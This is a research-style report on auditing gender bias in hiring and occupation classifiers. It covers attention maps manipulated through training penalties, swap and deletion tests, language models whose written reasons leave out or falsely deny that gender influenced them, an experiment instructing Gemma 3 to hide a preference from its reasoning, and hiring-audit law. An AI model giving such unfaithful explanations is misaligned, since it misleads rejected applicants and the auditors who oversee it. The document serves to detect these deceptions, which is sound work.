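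Habacker and colleagues left this study out of their replication because they thought such a small sample would add nothing of value. The objection is strongest for the trust ratings. With three people, averages of 3.00 and 2.67 are totals of 9 and 8 points, so the difference between the ordinary and the manipulated maps is one point from one student. The drop from 66% to 0% is much too large to come from one person's answers, but three graduate students may not read maps as a professional auditor would. No larger study appears to have repeated the experiment with manipulated attention maps.

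### Medical experts and ordinary attention weights

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked experts to use attention maps for a task from their own field. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial, with help from a very accurate classifier (average F1 score of 0.97). The interface showed the predicted type, its probability and the abstract. In some conditions, it also marked the words by their attention weights, which the researchers took from the last layer and averaged over heads.

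The experts found the marked words only slightly helpful. Carvallo and colleagues report average ratings from 1.57 to 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the article type and display. The experts rated the predicted probability as more helpful, with an average above 4 for every article type.

The ratings also depended on how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the marked words 2.58 when the weights were shown as background colour and 1.75 when they were shown as bars under the words. Background colour also scored lowest for mental demand on a workload questionnaire, at 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text, although plain text caused the least frustration. A trust rating therefore partly measures the display, which a developer can choose along with the weights.

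These results don't conflict with the fairly high trust ratings in the surgeon study, because the questions were different. An expert who can classify an abstract by reading it has little use for highlighted words, but an auditor checking whether a classifier used "she" depends more on the map, because the biography can't reveal this even to someone who knows medicine well. The surgeon study had only five experts and didn't compare their accuracy with and without the maps, so it shows what users like but doesn't establish what they learn from the maps.

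*Explain, Edit, and Understand* tested more directly whether explanations help people learn how a classifier behaves. Crowd workers tried to predict whether a classifier would label new hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and to edit reviews so that the classifier would become less confident. For a BERT classifier, popular methods for explaining individual predictions helped them no more than no explanation did.

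### Gendered words and task words in 600 people's decisions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a much larger experiment with biographies from the *Bias in Bios* dataset. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to classify 14 biographies as belonging to a professor or a teacher. Every biography came with a classifier's recommendation, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each correct answer.

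The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one using only words related to the task, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other using only words that predict gender. The gender words included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also words like "dance" and "engineering", which few readers would recognise as gendered. The researchers chose biographies for which both classifiers made the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw highlights from the first classifier, a third saw highlights from the second, and a third saw none. LIME produced the highlights, which the researchers could expect to be faithful because the classifiers were so simple.

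Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct. The six errors all followed stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

| Highlights | Correct decisions | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Gap between women and men in professors labelled as teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | not asked | 19.3 points |
| Task words | 56.9% | 3.53 | larger |
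| Gendered words | 58.0% | 2.54 | 9.7 points |

The fairness rating averages three answers, including how far the participant agreed that the classifier's procedures were free of bias. Since the recommendations were identical, the one-point difference comes from the highlights alone. This is strong evidence that people judge a classifier's fairness by whether they see gendered words highlighted. But the researchers did not ask the group without highlights to rate fairness, so the experiment can't show whether highlighted task words reassured people, highlighted gendered words alarmed them, or both.

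The participants who saw task words were partly right, because their classifier did not use pronouns. But it made the same six errors as the other classifier, about the same people. The absence of gender words from its highlights accurately reflected its input and was a poor guide to whether it treated women and men equally well.

Participants acted on these impressions. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered highlights than with task words, but the differences in accuracy between the three groups were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

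The gap between women and men still shrank, and the six women whom the classifiers labelled as teachers show how this can happen. Three were teachers and three were professors, so a participant who accepts all six labels gets three right. If a participant distrusts the labels and changes two at random, on average one change corrects an error and the other creates one. The participant still gets three right, but now mislabels only two of the three professors.

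In the experiment, highlighting gendered words led participants to mislabel fewer women professors and slightly more men professors as teachers. Highlighting task words reduced this error mainly for men, which widened the gap between women and men. The gendered highlights spread errors more evenly between women and men, which matters if an error could lose someone a job opportunity, but participants did not get better at spotting errors, so whether the result counts as fairer depends on the measure.

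The choice of biographies also made this result more likely. Because every wrong recommendation followed a stereotype, people who reacted against stereotypes would tend to narrow the gap. With a classifier whose errors were unrelated to gender, the same reaction could create a gap in the other direction.

### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The applicants came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or college to each profile. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the college, which could act as a proxy for gender because some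 were women's colleges.

Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant, including a bar for gender or college. Each participant judged ten applicants before the researchers said anything about bias. In each set of ten, the classifier approved two of the five women and three of the five men. The women's approval rate divided by the men's, which the researchers call gender parity, was therefore 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

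The next table gives the effect of adding the bar chart in this first round. The gender column compares 68 people who saw the chart with 51 who did not, and the college column compares 138 with 93.

| Effect of the explanation | Gender in the profile | College in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Named unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
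| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Gender parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People who saw a chart approved fewer women than people who saw none, whether the bar was for gender or for the college. Those who saw the gender bar noticed the bias, while those who saw the college bar mostly didn't. Both groups still made fairer decisions than the classifier alone, so the explanations removed part of the benefit of having a person involved.

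The explanations also raised accuracy, by about 4 points when the profile included gender and 2 points when it included the college. This gain is not reassuring, because the researchers had invented data in which women were less likely to repay. People who followed the biased classifier more closely would therefore look more accurate, since the data had the same bias.

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the classifier had approved women at a much lower rate than men. Some of the people who saw colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among people with charts, the warning about bias raised gender parity by 0.10, and the warning together with the information about colleges raised it by 0.16. But their parity did not differ significantly from that of people who had received neither a chart nor a warning. The warnings seem to have done little more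 than undo the harm from the charts.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

In the two large experiments, people responded differently to seeing that a classifier uses gender. They resisted its recommendations in the biography experiment but followed them more closely in the loan experiment. The tasks and measures differed, but what the explanations showed besides gender may also matter. The gendered highlights in the biographies came from a classifier that had no task words, so a participant who rejected "she" as a reason found little else in the highlights to support the recommendation. The loan charts also had bars for loan size, the applicant's job and other features. One participant accepted a prediction against a woman because the negatives "aside from gender still point towards being late".

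Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions. They cite an experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in which explanations led participants to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model. An ordinary attention map of a biography, with both "Ms." and "medicine" shaded, resembles the loan charts more than the gendered highlights. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that recruiters who see "Ms." shaded will correct for it.

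Research on other decisions gives little reason to expect explanations to help much. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of AI-advised decision making, concludes that explanations have often failed to help people rely on a system appropriately, and that many studies found them harmful. Explanations can make people more confident and make a system seem more useful without improving the decisions.

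The college results are also relevant to how people read a map with no gender words. The loan charts had not been manipulated, and they showed the college's effect on each prediction. Participants still failed to connect the college with gender, and some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise discrimination from the charts. A developer whose classifier relies on proxies may therefore not need to manipulate the explanation, because many readers will look for "she" and miss the words that stand in for it.

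## Tests that change the input instead of reading the weights

An auditor can change the gender words in a text, rerun the classifier and compare the outputs. This test doesn't depend on attention weights or gradients, so penalising attention to gender words doesn't help a developer pass it. To pass, the classifier would have to stop responding to those words in the submitted texts, which is what the auditor wants, or detect test inputs and treat them differently. Slack and colleagues' classifiers did the latter with LIME's artificial inputs, so an auditor should mix edited texts with real ones and submit the two versions of a text separately.

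### Deletion, swapping and error rates

Pruthi and colleagues found that their smaller classifiers hid their reliance on "she" in two ways, and deleting the word from the text prevents both. The embedding classifier enlarged the word's vector, which deletion removes. The BiLSTM's encoder copied information about the word into the representations of neighbouring words, and deletion leaves it nothing to copy.

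Swapping "she" for "he" is usually a stronger test than deleting the pronoun. In the manipulated example "She practices medicine", deleting "she" leaves the prediction as "physician", but replacing it with "he" changes the prediction to "surgeon". Deletion is still useful afterwards, because a neutral version shows whether male words raise a person's chances or female words lower them.

The third test compares error rates between women and men, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in their audit, and it can use stored predictions.

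| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A way to submit texts and a list of gender words | The prediction depends on the presence of those words | Whether gender or the odd wording made the difference |
| Swap | The same, and a counterpart for each word | The prediction depends on which gender the words state | Whether proxies also matter |
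| Error rates by gender | Predictions, real occupations and genders | The classifier works less well for one group | Whether gender words are the cause |

None of these tests requires the training code or the model's internal numbers. Swapping gender words takes care with grammar, since "her" becomes "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. First names also need to be swapped, or a text may refer to Mary as "he".

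### An invented audit of 1,000 biographies

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor receives a classifier that labels biographies "surgeon" or "physician" and places 0.01% of its attention mass on gender indicators. The auditor writes a female and a male version of each of 1,000 biographies and runs the classifier on both.

| | Male version: surgeon | Male version: physician | Total |
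|---|---|---|---|
| Female version: surgeon | 430 | 9 | 439 |
| Female version: physician | 51 | 510 | 561 |
| Total | 481 | 519 | 1,000 |

The swap changes 60 predictions. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, even one change proves that it relied on the swapped words in that biography. Statistics are needed only to estimate how often this would happen in other biographies. If the 1,000 are a random sample, the 95% interval is

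$$0.060 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.060 \times 0.940}{1000}} \approx 0.060 \pm 0.015$$

or between 4.5% and 7.5%.

In 51 of the 60 cases, the male version is the one labelled "surgeon". McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance, using only the pairs whose label changed. If the swap had no consistent direction, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 51 to 9 would occur about 3 times in 100 million. Overall, the male versions are labelled "surgeon" 4.2 percentage points more often, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.7 points.

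The auditor can conclude that the classifier relies on gender words, that male words favour "surgeon", and that the near-zero attention mass was misleading. The developer may not have meant to deceive anyone, since ordinary training can also produce low weights on words that matter. The other 940 predictions may still depend on gender, because the swap may have changed many of their probabilities without changing the label, and it left every proxy for gender in place.

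Suppose the auditor also knows that 500 of the people are surgeons, 73 of them women. The classifier correctly labels 58 of the women (79.5%) and 393 of the men (92.0%) as surgeons. The gap is 12.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 22 points. This comparison is much less precise than the swap test, which compares each biography with itself, because it compares different people and includes only 73 women.

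If no prediction had changed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the swap would change fewer than about 0.3% of predictions on similar biographies. That limit would apply only to the words on the auditor's list. If a language model can answer the same request differently, the auditor should first submit each text twice without changing it to see how many answers change by chance.

### Gendered language that survives a swap

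Swapping gender words can produce a man who attended a women's college or a woman who played in a men's league. A classifier has seen few such people in training, so a changed prediction may partly reflect how unusual the text is. More ambitious edits make this problem worse. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed features that might sway a decision and edited texts to add or remove them. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features because the edits risked changing something else.

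The more serious limit is that much gendered language is not on any list. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, studied such language in the biographies from the 2019 audit. They removed names, titles and pronouns and trained a model to guess from the remaining words whether a biography had used "she". The model was right 68% of the time, and they used its estimate to score how typically feminine each biography's language was.

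They then calculated, for the women in each occupation, the correlation between this score and the probability that an occupation classifier gave to the right occupation. A negative correlation for surgeons means that the classifier tends to give the right occupation a higher probability when a female surgeon's biography reads more like a man's. Finally, they measured how closely these correlations follow the share of women across the 28 occupations. The result would be 1 if feminine language always helped more in occupations with a larger share of women.

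They repeated the measurement after applying several fairness corrections. The correction that most narrowed the gap in true positive rates sets separate decision thresholds for women and men.

| Classifier with separate thresholds | Gap in true positive rates | Association with gendered language | Same, using only words unrelated to the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
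| Word vectors | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The correction closes the gap in error rates but leaves the association intact, because new thresholds don't change the order in which the classifier ranks the women. If an employer also removes the gender indicators from incoming biographies, a swap test has nothing to swap, so the classifier would pass both that test and the error-rate test while still ranking a female surgeon lower for writing in a typically feminine way.

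The last column affects how worrying this is, because some gendered words are also legitimate evidence of an occupation, as "computer" is for a software engineer. When Cheng and colleagues scored the language without such words, the association weakened for the two simpler classifiers and disappeared for BERT. These results are also correlations, not the effects of editing the text, so they don't prove that the wording itself changed the prediction for anyone.

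Training the classifier so that a second model cannot recover gender from its predictions reduced the association to 0.41 for bag of words and 0.55 for word vectors. But it left larger gaps in true positive rates than any other correction tried on those classifiers. An auditor who checks only one of the two measures could rank the corrections in the wrong order.

### Audits of single decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to check whether gender changed a rejected applicant's own result. The method scores each person twice, once with their real record and once with sex, race and age set to the values of a baseline group. It flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

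Barach tested the method on a classifier trained on census records, using high income as a stand-in for being shortlisted. The second score changed 8.0% of the decisions. Most of these changes turned acceptances into rejections, while 0.90% of decisions went from rejection to acceptance. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of those wrongful rejections, compared with 6% for a reviewer who picked cases by group membership.

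The study also tried flagging decisions by the share of total attribution that went to protected features. This did worse than guessing, because a large share doesn't change the decision for someone whose score is far from the threshold. The comparison somewhat favours double scoring, since Barach also used it to define a biased decision.

Correcting every flagged decision raised women's acceptance rate from 0.078 to 0.449 times men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the method treats as merit but which also correlate with sex. The data were tables rather than text, and a second test used criminal records, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real hiring tool. But proxies for sex would probably persist in such a tool too.

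### CVs with a known effect of gender

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built synthetic data to test how a classifier would treat a person who had lived as the other gender, which a swap test can't show. They wrote rules under which gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence whether an applicant is, for example, weak or outstanding. GPT-4o then turned each set of values into a CV-style personal statement. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers reran the rules with all other inputs fixed and had GPT-4o write the statement again, so the new version can differ in schooling as well as pronouns.

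The measure is the total change in a classifier's probabilities across all the labels, so a shift of 18 percentage points from one label to another counts as 0.36. The true effect of gender under the rules was 0.369. The measured effect was 0.432 for DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), 0.398 for T5 and 0.361 for Qwen 2.5, all of which were trained on the data. It was smaller for two language models with no training on the task, at 0.283 for Llama 3.1 and 0.208 for GPT-4o.

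A low figure here isn't necessarily good, because gender does affect qualifications in this invented world. But DeBERTa's figure is 17% above the true effect, so a classifier can exaggerate a pattern in its training data even without manipulation. Toker and colleagues think the developers of the two language models trained them to react less to demographic details.

They also used the CVs to grade methods that estimate how much a feature such as gender matters to a classifier. The best method, which finds the most similar existing text with the other value of the feature, put pairs of effects in the right order about 72% of the time, compared with only 52% for asking a language model to rewrite the text. Mechanically swapping pronouns avoids this problem, but an auditor who has a language model rewrite a whole CV "as if by a man" shouldn't assume the result measures the effect of gender.

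### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use general language models to assess résumés, and researchers have audited these models with edited résumés. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the largest recent study of résumé wording, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills were identical across versions. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

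The versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. A separate experiment on 300 résumés and four models varied the name, title and pronouns separately from these descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight cases, and the male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor who swapped only names and pronouns would have missed the rest. A language model wrote the descriptions and no human raters checked them, so real résumés may contain weaker signals.

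Removing names doesn't remove the signal either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The language models they tested guessed gender from these résumés with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, though the researchers had made this easy by choosing stereotyped hobbies, such as building computers for men and baking for women. Even without names, the 18 models in the hiring tests favoured résumés with hobbies and languages associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

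Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they gave language models simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. When they added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The gender effects were generally smaller than the race effects. A model can therefore pass a swap test with one prompt and fail it with another, so the auditor should use the employer's actual prompt.

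The direction of the bias also varies with the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 13 models on gender, using 48,048 paired applications for each, and report that the direction reversed between model generations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction may also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in the job advertisement. An employer who switches to a newer model therefore can't rely on the old audit, even to know which gender the model favors.

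Small audits can miss effects that are rare but large. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used nearly a million résumé summaries with systematically changed names to find such cases. The invented audit could detect a 6% change rate with its 1,000 biographies, but those biographies could easily include no example of a problem that affects one applicant in 5,000.

### Written reasons compared with swap tests

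Few recruiters who use a language model will see its attention weights. They are more likely to read its written explanation, which may be a few sentences or a longer chain of thought that the model produces before its answer. Like the attention maps of earlier classifiers, these explanations come with the decision, are easy to read, and can lead readers to assume that a factor missing from them played no part.

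Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which it had changed its decision when they changed the signals of race or gender. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and nothing in its neutral-sounding reasons would have led a reader to suspect bias.

Arcuschin and colleagues did this more systematically, with seven models deciding whether to interview candidates for a software job. They looked for features that shifted decisions in one direction when changed, by McNemar's test, and that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Gender met both criteria in five of the seven models, always in favour of women, with effects of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The study used only one job description, so it can't show whether the same models would favour women as surgeons or men as nurses.

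The other two models weren't necessarily unbiased. The method drops any feature that a model often discusses as a reason, and it counts "gender was not a factor" as discussing it. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on demographic details far more than the others, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The method therefore finds explanations that leave gender out but can miss those that falsely deny its influence.

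The researchers also created a case similar to the manipulated classifiers by instructing Gemma 3 to favour or disfavour a feature without mentioning this in its reasoning. Their method found the hidden preference in 34 of 40 cases and got its direction right every time. In the six misses, the check of the model's written reasons mistook related financial terms for an admission of the preference. Like the attention penalty, the instruction changed the model's explanation but not its reliance on the feature, so swapping the feature in the input could still reveal it.

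Asking a model to explain a decision before making it may increase disparities. When Tan, Khoo and colleagues tried this, the disparities did not consistently shrink, and for some models they grew.

Language models also write explanations of other models' decisions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models explain rejections to people, using data on credit, employment and education. The rejections came from random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. The language models received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Outside one dataset on school students, 45 of the 46 mentions of protected attributes were statements that the classifier had not used them. One, written to a law school applicant, read "your gender and race played no role in this decision".

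These statements were true in a narrow sense, because the researchers had trained the forests without the protected attributes. The researchers had said so in the prompt, and the language models repeated it with no way to check it. If a developer made the same claim about a classifier that did use gender, the language models would presumably repeat that too.

The study doesn't establish that gender "played no role", which is a stronger claim than that it "was not an input". In the employment data, 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had one to five years of work experience, a feature that the forest used. In the law school data, women more often had high undergraduate grades. Either feature could carry information about gender into the decision.

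Non-white law school applicants were also more likely to receive a statement that race played no role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included one for 38% of them and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. Explanations with such a statement had less room for the applicant's other details, so non-white applicants also learned less about which factors mattered.

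In the student data, three of the language models made the opposite error by including a student's health in the explanation, even though they were told in the prompt that the forest had never received it.

Swapping the recorded gender would not change these forests' predictions, because gender was never an input. To find out whether work experience or grades acted as proxies for gender, an auditor would have to compare the forests' error rates for women and men, which Van den Bulck and colleagues left out of their study.

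## What hiring-audit rules ask for

New York City requires employers to compare how often a hiring tool selects women and men, a calculation that doesn't involve attention maps. Other laws entitle rejected applicants to an explanation or give authorities access to the system. An attention map is most likely to count as evidence in an explanation, because the laws that require explanations largely let employers choose how to give them.

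A search found no hiring rule that mentions attention weights and no deployed hiring system known to have used deceptive attention. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because employers can meet most of their duties under hiring-audit rules without anyone examining how the developer trained the model.

### Selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that score, classify or rank people. It applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

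The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the figure that the auditor has to calculate:

$$\text{Impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48.0% and 47.0%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

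These figures come from counting the candidates the tool selects or scores highly. A developer can change them only by changing which candidates those are, so moving attention away from "she" doesn't by itself change the figures.

The impact ratio can detect the kind of gap that De-Arteaga and colleagues found. Suppose a hospital uses their bag-of-words classifier to screen applicants who are all surgeons, and interviews everyone it labels a surgeon. The hospital would interview 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.77. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

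But a tool can rely on gender words and still have a ratio well above 0.8. In the invented audit of 1,000 biographies, the classifier labelled 439 of the female versions and 481 of the male versions "surgeon". That is a ratio of 0.91, even though swapping the gender words changed 60 predictions.

Combining data from different jobs can hide much larger effects. An employer may use an audit based on several companies' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers about the law, those companies need not have used the tool for the same type of position. The next table shows an invented tool that favours men as surgeons and women as nurses, with the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

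| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Nurse | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The classifiers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' audit tended to err in these same directions.

That audit would not satisfy the law, because the researchers inferred gender from pronouns and the department does not allow inferred demographic data in a bias audit. The law exempts tools that search for people who have not applied for a job, so a recruiter could use a surgeon classifier to find candidates online without an audit.

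The rule comes closest to addressing attention weights in its definition of machine learning and similar techniques. It covers methods in which a computer at least partly determines the inputs and "the relative importance placed on those inputs". The definition helps decide which tools need an audit, but nobody has to report the importance of any input.

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor impact ratio. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

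### Enforcement of the New York law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the main findings. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department.

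These findings are about compliance with the law's procedures, so they don't show that any of the tools were biased. But they make it hard to treat a published audit as reliable evidence that a tool is fair, since the department apparently missed most of the problems.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. A demonstration could be useful if inspectors are allowed to submit their own résumés and change the gender words. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), which advises companies, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. The firm cites a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

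### Explanations under the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, such as an employer, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

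The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some hiring software falls outside the list. The annex covers specified uses in employment, not every AI system in the sector, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

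An employer could offer an attention map as part of this explanation. If the developer had trained the classifier with an attention penalty, a rejected surgeon might see "medicine" shaded and "she" almost white. An employer that bought the tool may not know that the map is misleading.

If the word "she" caused the rejection, it was surely a main element of the decision, so an explanation that omits it would not satisfy Article 86. But the article does not require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, and the applicant usually can't rerun the classifier. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The misleading attention map would fail that standard too, because it hides the applicant's reason to complain.

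### When the EU rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is less clear when applicants can start using the right to an explanation.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, an official page with the amended text. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, says that duties the amendments don't specifically cover keep their original dates. On this reading, the Article 86 right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies hiring systems as high-risk is postponed, so an employer could argue that Article 86 covers no hiring system until December 2027.

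Many existing systems may remain exempt even after the December 2027 date. The Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before that date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that a vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model under this exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

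A vendor might retrain an exempt classifier with an attention penalty, which leaves the network's structure unchanged. It is uncertain whether such retraining would count as a significant change in design.

### Colorado and California

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. The law requires disclosures after an adverse outcome, such as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity. It covers tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*.

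The attorney general must also clarify by rule what these disclosures have to contain, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. Those rules could settle whether a list of highlighted words is enough. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who distrusts an explanation cannot sue under it.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law no longer requires impact assessments. These assessments might have helped to check such explanations.

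California regulates hiring tools through both employment and privacy law. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. These records could help an investigator compare outcomes for women and men. Separate privacy regulations, which companies have until January 2027 to comply with, let job applicants ask about the logic behind an automated decision. An employer could try to answer with an attention map. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described the requirements for employers as increasingly complex.

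### Access to the model and its training

For some systems, the amended AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to provide access to the system and explain it. The office can also inspect the company's premises, copy its data and appoint outside experts. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities would normally supervise a small classifier from a hiring-software vendor. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request documentation through those authorities.

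The technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare may be the most useful document for finding an attention penalty. It has to describe what the system is designed to optimise for, and an honest description would mention the penalty. This duty has been postponed to December 2027. Authorities can also request a system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The source code they receive may not include the code used to train the model.

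An auditor needs different access to find reliance on gender words than to find the penalty itself:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Reliance on gender words | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Compare selection rates, and error rates if the correct answers are known | Not established | Not revealed |
| Ability to submit texts | Swap or delete gender words | Revealed | Not revealed |
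| The finished model | Also examine every layer and head, vector lengths and gradients | Revealed | Sometimes suspected |
| The model, training data and training code | Also read the loss and retrain the model | Revealed | Revealed if the code is genuine |

An auditor with access to the finished model can check whether its attention matches its behaviour. In Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM classifier, under the stronger penalty, gender indicators' share of the attention was less than 1/650 of their share of the words. If swapping those words also changed many predictions, an auditor would have good reason to suspect manipulation.

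A cautious developer could avoid such an extreme figure by using the weaker penalty. With it, the embedding classifier placed 4.6% of its attention on gender indicators, close enough to their 6.5% share of the words to look unremarkable. Ordinary training can also produce low attention on important words, as it did with the ranks and percentiles in the admissions letters.

The training code would show the penalty, but a developer could remove it before handing the code over. The auditor can check for this by retraining the classifier with the supplied code. For the BiLSTM, code without the penalty should produce an attention mass of about 50% on gender indicators, so a delivered model with less than 0.01% was almost certainly trained differently. A small difference would prove little, because attention mass also varies between ordinary training runs, as the replication found for BERT.

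A term in the loss that lowers the attention weight on "she" doesn't prove an intent to deceive, since it may be there to make attention maps more plausible, like the terms Nguyen and colleagues used. Reading the code also wouldn't show whether the classifier still used the word. To find out, the auditor would have to change the pronoun and run the classifier again.
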